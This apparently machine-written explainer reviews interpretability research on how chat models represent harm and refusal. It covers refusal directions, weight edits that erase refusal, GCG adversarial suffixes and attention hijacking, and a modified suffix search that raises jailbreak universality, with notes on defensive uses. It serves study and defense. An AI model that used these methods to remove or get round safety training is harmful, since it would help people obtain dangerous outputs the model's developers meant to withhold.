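# Using interpretability findings about refusal to design jailbreaks

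## What are refusal, jailbreaks and access to a model's internals?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn these models into chat assistants through further training, part of which makes them refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between the request and the reply, has partly explained how refusal arises and why some jailbreaks defeat it. Both attackers and defenders have used those explanations.

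### How a chat model processes a request

A component called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers, so a prompt of a hundred tokens enters the model as a hundred vectors, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each of them:

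new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that processes each token separately. An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, samples one token and appends it to the text. It repeats this process a few hundred times to write a reply.

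Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif note in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) that attention is the only component that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. Any information from a request that affects the first word of the reply must therefore reach the last token of the prompt through attention.

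Chat software, not the user, adds that last token. It wraps each message in a template of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call the template tokens that follow the request "post-instruction tokens" in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention has carried information from the request into them.

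Refusal depends heavily on those few positions. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared harmful and harmless requests of equal length in six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Attention at the final position shifted away from the request and towards the template when the request was harmful. They then ran harmful requests while swapping in activations from harmless ones, a technique known as activation patching. Swaps at the template tokens increased compliance much more than swaps at the request tokens. They interpret this to mean that safety training has produced a shortcut, in which the model's response to harm relies on a summary held in the template.

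*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the same template tokens partway through a reply and found that the activations there separated harmful text from harmless text, more cleanly the longer the reply had run. The pattern held across Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a dependence on templates in behaviour too, as some models' measured safety changed a good deal when the role markers were removed.

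### Refusal training

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the usual training sequence in its guide to attacks on machine learning. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a vast amount of internet text. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts it on a much smaller set of ideal answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it to give replies that score well on a learned measure of human preference. Many developers also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Refusal comes from these later stages, which limit how the model uses what it learned in pre-training but don't reliably remove it. NIST notes that attackers can try to re-enable the harmful capabilities.

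*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that standard safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. This training makes the model likely to open with an apology when it is asked for something harmful. If the reply opens some other way, the training does much less to prevent the rest of a harmful answer.

This looks like a result of the usual training recipe rather than something inherent to language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version by measuring how strongly each suppressed unsafe tokens at each position of a reply. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, on the paper's scale. The staged models were also more resistant to attacks that supplied the first words of the reply.

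### Jailbreaks, by hand and by machine

NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. Interpretability researchers use the word more broadly. For example, Arditi and colleagues apply it to editing an open model's weights to erase the refusal direction. This is a direction in activation space along which activity rises when the model is about to refuse.

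People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, as prompts in ordinary language. NIST sorts them by the weakness they exploit. Some create a conflict between the model's objectives, for instance with a role-play in which the model can't both follow the user's instructions and refuse. Others put the request in a form that the model can process but that its refusal training didn't cover. The standard example is translation into a rare language. Attackers have since automated this work by using a second language model to write and revise the prompts and a third to score the results. This method requires access only to the target model's replies.

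The other main kind is the adversarial suffix, a string found by an automated search that an attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. These strings are usually gibberish to people. Later work uses the search method GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) as its baseline, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening more likely, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. It tries to minimize −log p(agreeable opening | request + suffix), using gradients to estimate how a change in the input would affect that value. Computing these gradients requires the model's weights. Zou and colleagues ran the search over many requests and several small models at once to achieve universality, meaning that one suffix works on a large share of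 different harmful requests.

GCG predates most of the interpretability findings about refusal. Its inventors knew from experience with hand-written prompts that the opening of the model's reply mattered, but they could not explain how a suffix changes the activations that produce that opening.

### Three levels of access

An attacker who has a model's weights can run a white-box attack. They can read every activation, compute gradients, change the vectors while the model runs, or edit the model itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this to an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights. They can also leave out any safeguard outside the weights, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. For a closed model, only the developer and the people it admits have this access. Some companies offer an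 intermediate level of access by letting customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. NIST counts this as a form of control over the model, even though the customer never sees the weights.

People without access to a model's internals, who usually include the users of closed models, see only its replies. Attacks made with only this access are called black-box attacks. Some services also return a little more information, such as the probabilities of the tokens the model produces.

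An attacker who can't see a closed model's internals can build an attack on an open model, where the internals are visible, and then try it on the closed one. This is called transfer. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2 with suffixes made on small open models, but only 2.1% on Claude. Those systems are long out of date. Transfer still matters because without it, a finding about an open model's internals would be of little use to an outsider attacking a closed one. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Matt Fredrikson, one of Zou's co-authors, said that people can attack a big closed model by learning how to attack small, freely available ones.

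### Measuring whether an attack works

Attack success rate, in its simplest form, is the share of attempts that a judge counts as harmful compliance. The judge may be a person, a list of stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The rate changes with the choice of judge, sometimes by a large amount.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with three judges. Translating the requests into rare languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the 50 replies that the classifier's procedure had selected from one model and found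 that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The language-model judge was more lenient than the classifier on a fictional-scenario attack, with a success rate of 37.3% compared with the classifier's zero.

Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on 400 replies. JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT, which checks for refusal and then grades the answer, reached 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier reached 88.3%. JADES's developers built that dataset, which might have favored it, but JADES also came first on a second dataset from the makers of a rival judge.

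An accuracy of around 90% sounds reassuring until the attack is weak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Mu found a false positive rate of 5.8% for JADES. If that rate held for an attack that never worked, the attack's measured success rate would still average 5.8%. A judge's errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

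A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on the requests used to test it. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" requests in a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues and found questions about how to use adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke the policy it was supposed to test. Answering such questions raises the success rate even though the model hasn't failed.

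Reported success rates also depend on the number of tries. Most papers count requests rather than attempts, and many treat a request as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. Huang and colleagues compared the best of 392 replies under their own method (89%) with a single reply under GCG (31%) and concluded that their method was the more effective attack.

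Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, 50 times each and reached a success rate of 83%. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no successes when they sent the same model each of their requests once. With 100 replies per request, their success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% by their own informal reading of the replies.

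Even with all of this held fixed, the set-up around the model, such as the system prompt, can affect the result more than the attack does. Arditi and colleagues' weight edit scored 22.6% on Llama 2 7B with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference on Qwen 7B.

So a success rate means little on its own. To show that knowledge of a model's internals strengthens an attack, a researcher has to run the attack with and without that knowledge, on the same requests, with the same judge and the same number of tries. The uplift is the difference in success rate or in the effort required. The baseline should be the best attack available to someone without that knowledge.

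### Who gains from explaining why jailbreaks work?

Defenders can use the same knowledge. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and Fredrikson argued at the time that understanding how to mount an attack "is often the first step in developing a strong defense". The later interpretability work is harder to judge from a general preference for openness or caution, because single papers now serve both attack and defense. Ben-Tov and colleagues, for example, used one finding about attention to strengthen jailbreak suffixes and then to weaken them. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more from such a finding depends on how refusal works inside the model, who holds the weights, and what an attacker could have done without the explanation.

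## How does a model represent harm and refusal?

Interpretability researchers often assume that a language model represents a concept, such as a topic or sentiment, as a direction in activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation lies along that direction. Under this assumption, the refusal direction is the one that represents refusal.

### The refusal direction

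Arditi and colleagues looked for that direction by comparing averages. They ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the request, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ(harmful) is the mean activation over the harmful requests at one token position and one layer, and μ(harmless) is the mean over the harmless requests at the same position and layer. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The dot product x · r̂ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It measures how far an activation x extends in the direction of r̂.

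Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. If harmful requests averaged (5, 3) and harmless ones averaged (1, 0), then r would be (4, 3), which has length 5, and r̂ would be (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average scores 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.8 along this direction, and the harmless average scores 0.8. A new request with activation (4, 2) scores 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.4, which is 72% of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one.

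Each combination of token position and layer yields a candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing the model's other behavior least. Since they chose the direction for its effects, some effect was expected, but it was much less obvious in advance that in each model they tried, a single vector would work on new requests.

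### Causal tests of the direction

High scores along r̂ for harmful requests could be correlated with refusal without causing it. To test for a causal effect, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations while the model ran and examined its replies. They did this in 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024, spanning five families and 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

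In one test, researchers removed the refusal direction, r̂, by setting every activation's component along r̂ to zero and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before this change. Afterward, refusal rates fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers.

In the other test, Arditi and colleagues added the direction r to the activations on 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers concluded that r is necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

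Removing the refusal direction did little damage to the models' measured abilities. Arditi and colleagues tested this with a permanent, mathematically equivalent version of the removal. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics) changed by no more than 1.5 points. Llama 3 70B, for instance, went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers note that its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

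Some of that drop seems to come from how they estimated the direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for a direction that controls refusal, with a penalty for changing replies to harmless requests. Removing this direction lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than removing the difference in means. So the difference in means probably picks up some information unrelated to refusal.

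Arditi and colleagues were also unsure what their direction means. They use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and say that it could instead represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name. The yoga reply fits either harm or refusal, since the model both declined and described yoga as harmful. The averages can't separate the two, because the models refused the same harmful requests that were used to compute them. Separating them requires harmful requests that a model answers or harmless requests that it refuses.

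### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They then checked whether the activations for these requests resembled those for harmful requests that it refused or those for harmless ones that it answered.

At the last token of the user's request, the mismatched requests grouped by content, so a harmful request that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, they grouped by behavior, so the same request lay closer to the harmless requests that the model had also answered. Zhao and colleagues chose these two positions because deleting the template tokens made models much less likely to refuse. This fits Leong and colleagues' finding that refusal relies on those tokens.

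Grouping is correlational evidence, so Zhao and colleagues went on to intervene. They computed a second difference in means at the last token of the request and called it the harmfulness direction. To compare it with the refusal direction they used cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the toy space above, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0, so an activation can move any distance along one without changing its score on the other. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

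Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is their main causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies a request and that the refusal direction mostly doesn't.

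The test can tell the two directions apart only on harmless requests. For a harmful request, the normal answer is "Certainly", and either adding the refusal direction or subtracting the harmfulness direction turned it into "No". A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" answers the question, while a true refusal would mean declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction makes the model produce words with a refusing sense, and that the context determines which words. They agreed that it remains open whether models represent the act of declining at all, or only the words that usually go with it.

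Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated this kind of test on newer models with mixed results. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter version of the test, which fixed the length of the added vector and compared it with random directions, the harm direction flipped no answers in Llama. The causal claim is therefore well supported in some models but doubtful in Llama 3.1.

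Training experiments also distinguish the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the refusals went away but the harmfulness signal barely changed. Reblitz-Richardson studied how refusal forms in OLMo-3, whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. By the end of pretraining, the directions for moral content had nearly stabilized, with a cosine of 0.999 to their final pretraining form, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. Safety training therefore appears to create most of the refusal signal in a model that already represents moral content.

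### Differences between models and languages

Several studies from 2026 looked for the same separation elsewhere. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before answering. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and checked their results in five model families. All of the studies report that harm and refusal are at least partly separate, but their similarity figures vary widely.

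| Study | Model | Where the refusal direction comes from | Cosine with the harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 | End of the template | About 0.1 |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | Refused versus answered replies, at the verdict | At most 0.10 at any layer; 0.04 to 0.15 by language |
| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | A position after the request | 0.16 |
| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | The model's written reasoning | 0.49 |
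| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | End of the request | 0.977 |

The three figures for GPT-OSS-20B depend heavily on how the cosine was measured. For the measurement at the end of the request, Reblitz-Richardson built the harm and refusal directions from overlapping sets of examples, so a cosine near 1 was almost inevitable. The two higher figures also use activations rescaled to a common spread. A low cosine needs careful interpretation too, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. In OLMo-3, the cosine expected by chance is about 0.012. By that standard, a cosine of 0.1 or 0.16 indicates a relationship that is weak but probably not zero.

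The studies also disagree about how the harm and refusal directions relate across layers. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge in the late ones. Kompella and Mahajan found them nearly perpendicular at every layer of Sarvam-30B. The studies used different models, but they also defined the directions differently. Chua and colleagues compared harmful with harmless prompts at two positions, while Kompella and Mahajan derived their refusal direction from replies in which the model had refused or complied. Nobody has applied both definitions to both models, so these results don't show that one architecture separates harm from refusal more than the other.

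The findings conflict more seriously over which direction controls behavior. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests that Sarvam-30B had answered in Indian languages and added the harm direction as the model wrote each token. The model then refused 65% of them, compared with about 13% when they added a random direction of the same length. Adding the harm direction made it refuse only 4% of harmless requests. Their refusal direction worked in at most one of five trials. These results are the reverse of what Arditi and colleagues would predict, although five trials are very few and the two groups defined the refusal direction differently. Adding the harm direction in a single pass through the model had no effect on the output. It had to be added throughout the reply, which suggests that this model settles on a refusal gradually as it reasons.

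The same experiments help explain why models refuse less reliably in some languages. Sarvam-30B's harm directions for five Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with English, so the model represents harm in much the same way in all six. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized sub-networks, or experts. The experts most associated with harm in English overlapped considerably with those in the Indian languages in the middle layers (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but hardly at all by the last layer (0.03). Kompella and Mahajan suggest this divergence as a possible cause of the difference in refusal rates. Their evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether changing the routing would remove the difference.

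Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to the model's reply, averaging activations over its opening to extract new harm and refusal directions. In late layers, each direction aligned with its counterpart from the prompt, while harm and refusal stayed nearly perpendicular to each other. The harm signal could also rise while the model was writing a harmful answer, even if it had been low for the prompt. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined conversations in which an attacker spreads a request over several messages. It found weak similarity between the harm direction and the direction that separates successful from failed attacks, and describes the two as "partially distinct". This evidence is correlational, and whether an attack succeeds is only a rough stand-in for refusal.

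### How harm leads to refusal

If the signals are separate, something in the model has to connect them. One tool for tracing the connection is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions "features" and hope each one corresponds to a recognizable concept.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for features that affect refusal in each of seven categories of harm. They treated features that appeared in every category as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some categories as harm features. When they suppressed the harm features, the activity of the refusal features at the end of the prompt fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in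 Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", also fell.

This is causal evidence that harm features come first and drive refusal features, but it has limits. Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by how widely they appeared rather than by meaning, so they would have counted a general harm feature as a refusal feature. They also considered only features close to the refusal direction, so they would have missed any part of the mechanism that lies elsewhere.

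*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compared the contributions of different parts of the network. The MLPs' outputs generally pointed towards refusal about as much for harmless prompts as for harmful ones. Several attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) pointed that way mainly when the prompt was harmful. The paper suggests that the MLPs supply a constant push towards refusal, which attention adjusts according to the content. These measurements cover only the direction of each component's contribution, so they don't establish what would happen without that component.

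It is also unclear how much of what a model represents about right and wrong influences refusal. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments. He swapped part of the activation from one request into the other and measured how much of the effect of swapping the whole activation this reproduced, for both refusal and the model's moral judgments. In OLMo-3, swapping the largest set of moral directions reproduced 66% of the effect on judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction did at least as well for refusal, at 33%. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow harm signal, and most of what drives refusal lies outside the moral directions.

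In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so refusal seems to draw on moral content broadly. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive, and the evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is correlational. The OLMo-3 experiment is weak evidence for a general account because it used only 42 pairs and the model refused just 17% or so of the most severe requests to begin with.

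Refusal can be removed more cleanly from some models than from others. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 hardly affected its moral judgments, but in Llama-3.1-8B it lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to about 60%. Removing random directions from Llama-3.1-8B left accuracy at about 75%. General tests of knowledge and mathematics, like those Arditi and colleagues relied on most, could easily miss such a loss.

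### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction is enough to turn refusal off or on. That doesn't make it the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found whole regions of them. They describe these regions as cones. Given perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ, the cone contains every combination

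λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors, this is the quarter-plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the vectors so that directions throughout the cone would pass both of the earlier causal tests, and then checked 256 random samples from each cone. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Results got worse as the dimension rose, and they did so sooner in smaller models.

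A cone could still reflect one mechanism that many vectors happen to disturb. Perpendicular vectors don't rule this out, because they are independent only within a layer. Later layers transform activations non-linearly and can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues tested a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

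They therefore set a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions whose removal reduced refusal much more than removing random directions did, though each additional direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together progressively increased harmful compliance, while removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not. These results are the best causal evidence that refusal has more than one component.

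Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may be less distinct than they look, because they trained all of them to produce the same target replies. Removing just one mechanism also reduces refusal, which it shouldn't do much if several mechanisms could each produce a refusal alone. This suggests that the components add up, and that the model refuses when their total is high enough. That would explain why one well-chosen direction can control a process with several parts.

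In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 types of request, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. This is compatible with a finding by Zhao and colleagues that refusal directions stay fairly consistent across categories of harm, because Zhao's team looked only at harmful requests.

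Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. As the strength increased, they refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The style of refusal varied by direction, from citing a policy to asking for missing information. The directions differed more when they were removed. Removing the safety direction largely stopped safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types suppressed refusal in every category.

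So the single-direction account describes well how to control refusal, but it is less good at explaining how the model produces it. Joad and colleagues don't take even their own interventions as proof that a model normally uses these directions when it refuses. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to a style or subject. Adding a single vector changes all of these features at once, which would hide the structure from anyone who looked only at refusal rates.

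Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for small sets of features whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests. Many of the features in those sets were inactive on the prompts where they mattered. When the researchers removed only the active features, compliance fell from 70% to 43% of 861 requests in Llama and from 33% to 12% in Gemma. They attribute this to backup features, which become active only after others are removed. Removing equal numbers of random active features made Llama comply with none of the requests and Gemma with five, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the effect.

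Removing a single feature can understate its importance, because a backup feature may take over. Backups are also evidence against any account of refusal that simply adds up the effects of the features active on a prompt. Prakash and colleagues ranked features with a linear model, which assumes that each feature contributes separately. Removing the top-ranked features from Llama made it comply with only 101 requests. A method that allowed for interactions between pairs of features did considerably better.

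The features' names are less reliable than the evidence of their effects. Many of the features that mattered for refusal had automatically generated descriptions about punctuation or programming. Prakash and colleagues also assigned features to categories of harm according to the prompts that activated them, but human annotators who read the descriptions and examples agreed with the assignments only 13.42% of the time. Earlier work that they cite found only about 30% overlap between the features of autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Removing a set of features can show that it matters for refusal in a particular model, but not that a second autoencoder would contain the same features or that anyone has correctly identified what they represent.

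## Why do adversarial suffixes stop a model from refusing?

Arditi and colleagues used their refusal direction to study one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They chose 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each three times: unaltered, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random strings controlled for any effect of simply adding text. For each run they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt.

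The similarity was very high for the unaltered requests and stayed high with the random strings. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix in place, their attention shifted to the suffix and they contributed much less to the refusal direction. They describe this as the suffix "hijacking" the heads' attention.

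This evidence is narrow because it comes from one suffix, already known to work on many requests, and one model, which was small by 2024 standards. The researchers also observed the shift in attention without reversing it to see whether refusal would return, so the shift could have been a side effect of whatever stopped the refusal.

### Attention to the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found the same shift in four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They ran GCG on 100 harmful requests and calculated an attention rate for every head:

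attention rate = attention to the request with the suffix / attention to the request alone

A rate of 1 means that the suffix took no attention away from the request. In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so any extra text takes a share, which probably explains why the rate started at 0.8 instead of 1. The further drop to 0.3 came with optimization.

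Hu and colleagues also took finished attacks and replaced random parts of the added text with a placeholder. The more of the text they left intact, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. They saw this with GCG and two other kinds of jailbreak. This is still a correlation, because replacing tokens changes everything those tokens do, not just how much attention they attract.

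They also intervened on attention directly. When they sharpened the model's attention, so that it concentrated on fewer tokens of the prompt, attacks succeeded less often. They give two possible reasons. The sharpened attention might focus on the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or it might focus on the added text, so that the model attends too little to the request to write anything useful to the attacker. Only the first would show that restoring attention to the request restores refusal, so this result is inconclusive too.

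A similar pattern appears in tasks that don't involve refusal. *Logicbreaks* (2024) studied models that had to follow written rules, such as recipes for making items in a crafting game. Text designed to make a model ignore one of the rules lowered the model's attention to that rule in several layers. Drawing attention away may therefore be a general way for later text to override earlier text, with adversarial suffixes as one example.

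### What a suffix leaves unchanged

Attention carries information only forwards, so a suffix can't change the activations at the tokens of the request, which comes before it. Any information the model has computed there about the request's harmfulness remains. The suffix can only change how much of that information reaches later tokens, and what else reaches them.

Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. They point out an apparent conflict with an earlier study, which found that such suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, as later work by Zhao and colleagues indicates.

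The request's tokens can attend to an adversarial string placed before the request, but not to a suffix. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports successful GCG attacks on Vicuna, Qwen and Mistral models with the string in either position. An explanation that requires the string to be right next to the template tokens at the end of the prompt would therefore be too narrow, although those tokens can also attend to a string at the beginning.

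### From the suffix to the template

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the hijacking account on a much larger scale and by intervention. They used about 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful requests on Gemma2-2B, a small open model released in 2024. About 300 of the suffixes came from finished searches, and the rest were intermediate versions. The suffixes therefore ranged widely in strength, but many were closely related.

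In their main experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked only the attention from the suffix to the template tokens at the very end of the prompt, and the suffixes largely stopped working. In a second experiment, they copied activations from successful attacks into those template positions, and the model complied again. The two experiments show that the suffix's effect on a handful of template tokens is critical to the attack and enough to reproduce much of its effect.

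A suffix can affect the first word of the reply only through the last token of the prompt, but every later word can attend to the suffix directly. The blocking intervention left this direct route open, so the suffix could in principle have kept pushing the model towards compliance throughout the reply. On Gemma2-2B, that route wasn't enough for the attack to succeed. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism "shallow" because it acts just before the model starts to write.

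It also fits Leong and colleagues' finding that ordinary refusals depend on a summary of the request held in the template tokens. A suffix that controls what goes into those tokens doesn't need to change anything else to stop the model from refusing.

### Measuring how strongly a suffix hijacks attention

To explain why some suffixes work on many requests and others on a few, Ben-Tov and colleagues needed to measure how strongly a suffix takes over the template tokens. Attention weights alone are a poor measure, because a token can receive a large weight and still contribute very little. A token's contribution is its weight multiplied by a vector computed from its activation.

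The total that attention adds to a template token is a sum of such contributions, which can be grouped by where they come from:

y = y(request) + y(suffix) + y(other tokens)

The dominance score measures how much of the total, y, the suffix accounts for. Apart from scaling, it is a dot product:

dominance of the suffix = y(suffix) · y

A contribution scores high when it is large and points in the same direction as the total. Suppose the vectors have two entries instead of thousands, and the only contributions are (3, 3) from the suffix and (1, −1) from the request. The total is (4, 2). The suffix scores 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 18 and the request scores 1 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 2, so the suffix accounts for 90% of the combined score.

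GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance scores, and those with higher scores tended to be more universal. The correlation was moderate (0.55), so a suffix's dominance score only partly predicts how universal it is.

The correlation between dominance and the number of requests a suffix works on may not be causal, because the sample includes suffixes from different stages of the same search. Later suffixes have been optimized more, which might increase both. An experiment that deliberately raises dominance can test whether it has an effect of its own.

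### One finding used for attack and defense

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran that experiment by changing the GCG search to favor suffixes with high dominance over the final template tokens. Using the same amount of compute as the ordinary search, the modified search raised average universality on all three small open models they tried, from 11.2% to 20.9% on one, from 2.1% to 9.5% on another, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on the third.

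These gains are the best evidence that dominance contributes to universality, but they vary widely between models. The suffixes became more than four times as universal on the model where GCG had done worst, and only about a tenth more universal where it had done best. The gains are also averages over suffixes, so they don't directly measure the benefit to an attacker, who could make a batch of suffixes and keep only the best one.

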